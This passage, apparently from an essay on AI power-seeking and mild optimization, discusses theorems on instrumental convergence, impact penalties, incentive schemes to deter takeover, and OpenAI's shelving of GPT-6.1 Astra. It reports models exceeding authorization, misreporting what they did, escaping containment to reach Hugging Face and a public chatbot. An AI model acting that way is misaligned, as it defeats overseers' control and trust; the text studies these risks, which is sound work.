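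A player who presses random buttons soon runs into a ghost, but one who picks a random destination and can reach it usually has to stay alive to get there. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to grow with capability. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an algorithm that can't find its way out of the first room will stay there whatever items the developers reward. An algorithm that can explore the neighbouring rooms will leave if a sword outside is worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable.

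The theorem counts ways of setting a system's goal, but developers don't choose among them at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection to the 2021 theorem on which Turner and Tadepalli built, and thinks much of his criticism also applies to later versions. An agent that values being shut down more than anything else will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on.

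Thorstad also changes the environment to show how much the result depends on counting states. In the original model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. He replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same can no longer infer the agent's preferences from the number of states, so the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

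An AI system with some interest in power isn't necessarily a danger to humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish a catastrophic risk, someone would have to show that AI systems are likely to value power enough to disempower humanity for it. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't proved that developers will build such systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a related prediction, on the condition that trained systems optimize the reward used to train them. Turner has argued elsewhere that they needn't.

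Thorstad's objections greatly weaken the theorem as a forecast, but it still matters for designing mild systems. A satisficer that considers every possible outcome is not protected merely by accepting an outcome that is less than the best. The protection has to come from its goal or from a base distribution that already favours ordinary plans. A system that imitates people is harder to retarget because what people usually do limits what it will do.

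### Ways to keep a system restrained

Designers can directly penalize a system for gaining power. Turner discussed one such method, attainable utility preservation, on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. The method penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. A robot would receive a large penalty for taking over a building's power supply but very little for fetching coffee.

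Even with a penalty, a system still needs mild optimization. According to Arbital, a system could try as hard as possible to reduce its impact to zero, with strange results, and strong optimization would find any flaw in how the designer measured impact. A mild optimizer would be less likely to find one. The penalty also has to count the power of anything the system builds, or the system could keep its own power low and let a helper acquire more.

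Another approach changes the target from "at least nine" to "nine on average". *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. Such an agent has a reason not to become a maximizer, which would overshoot. However, a coin flip between 0 and 18 also averages nine, so the designer has to limit the variation as well. The agent might also build a powerful helper to hit the target exactly, which is the kind of loophole that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

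Developers could also make cooperation more attractive to a system with unwanted goals. Some unwanted preferences, such as a desire for a high score on each task, take few resources to satisfy. Developers could promise nearly the full score unless they catch the system undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. Suppose the system values a full score at 1, a failed takeover at 0 and the promised score at 0.99, and believes there is a 95% chance that the developers will keep their promise. Cooperation is then worth 0.94. A takeover could gain the system at most a full score, so attempting one is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 94%. Without the promise, if the system expected an average score of 0.3 from honest work, a 31% chance would be enough.

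A system that no longer has to work for its score might also cheat less, which would make it more useful for work that is hard for people to check. But it might try less hard, and developers would have to measure which effect was larger. The method fails if the system also has ambitious goals that developers can't easily satisfy. It could even make matters worse, because once the easily satisfied goals are met, the ambitious ones may have more influence over what the system does.

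A broader proposal is to build only systems for which more is not always better. Such a system could have the goal of finding one cure for a cancer, but not of making as much money as possible. The boundary is hard to draw, because two systems with limited tasks could together pursue an unlimited goal. One could write a plan for making as much money as possible, and the other could carry it out. Restrained systems might also be unable to stop a careless developer who built an unrestrained one.

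### Why users pay for persistence

People in the field often use "alignment tax" to mean what a developer gives up for safety, such as performance, speed, money or an earlier release. Yudkowsky and Soares think companies won't accept this tax to build lazy systems, because users won't want an AI system to be lazy about their requests and the industry is competitive. They offer no sales figures or user studies, but the commercial incentive is easy to see.

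If an agent needs two hours to complete a job but stops eight times to ask for permission, and the user takes half an hour to reply each time, the job takes six hours. A rival that never asks would finish in two hours, and one that asks only about the one step that could do serious damage would finish in two and a half. Most of the delay comes from asking about harmless steps, so better judgement about when to ask would remove that delay without making the agent less persistent.

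Customers may also want restraint if they pay for the damage an agent causes. Suppose a more persistent agent saves $20 per job but causes $50,000 of damage in one job out of 1,000. The expected damage is $50 per job, so a customer who had to pay for it would choose the restrained agent. If the damage fell on somebody else, the customer would save $20 per job by choosing the persistent one. Competition therefore discourages restraint most when outsiders bear the harm. For example, Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

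### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr that relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at completing demanding jobs from start to finish without help. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the model.

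GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to exceed its authorization. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", a tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

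OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave an account of the decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that is consistent with the views of mild optimization's critics. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she said (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Reporter.gr adds that Jain wanted to keep the model within its limits without making it lazy when it met an obstacle.

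This is unusually direct evidence that a leading developer sees persistence and restraint as conflicting, though it doesn't show that they must conflict. A missing software library and a refused permission are both obstacles, and a model rewarded only for finishing may learn to get around either. Training that distinguished between them could preserve persistence where the user wants it. GPT-6 Astra's results in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks suggest that a developer can sometimes improve persistence and restraint together.

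The shelving also refutes the strongest form of the competitive argument, that no company will give up a more capable product for safety. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to offer. The company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News. OpenAI gave up only the new model's advantage over the old one, and only for a limited time.

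OpenAI had also interrupted training that month, after an internal research model that was supposed to work offline got around the restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

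A short pause sets a developer back much less than a permanent limit. Suppose the length of job that models can handle doubles every four months. A company that stops for two weeks will fall about 8% behind a rival that continues. If a permanent limit instead halved the company's rate of progress, after a year its models could handle jobs 2.8 times as long as at the start, compared with eight times for the rival. A company that accepts an occasional pause might therefore still refuse a permanent limit.

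Competitive pressure may also have been unusually weak that September. OpenAI was under scrutiny over several incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. A company has less to lose by waiting when its main rival is also talking about slowing down. The decision might have been different if a competitor had been about to release an equally capable model.

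None of these decisions shows how much restraint reduces a model's performance or sales. OpenAI didn't release a deliberately less persistent version of GPT-6.1 Astra that anyone could compare with the original. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train several versions of one model with different penalties for exceeding their authorization. It could then record how much useful work each version completed, how often each overstepped, and which one customers chose when they knew both figures.
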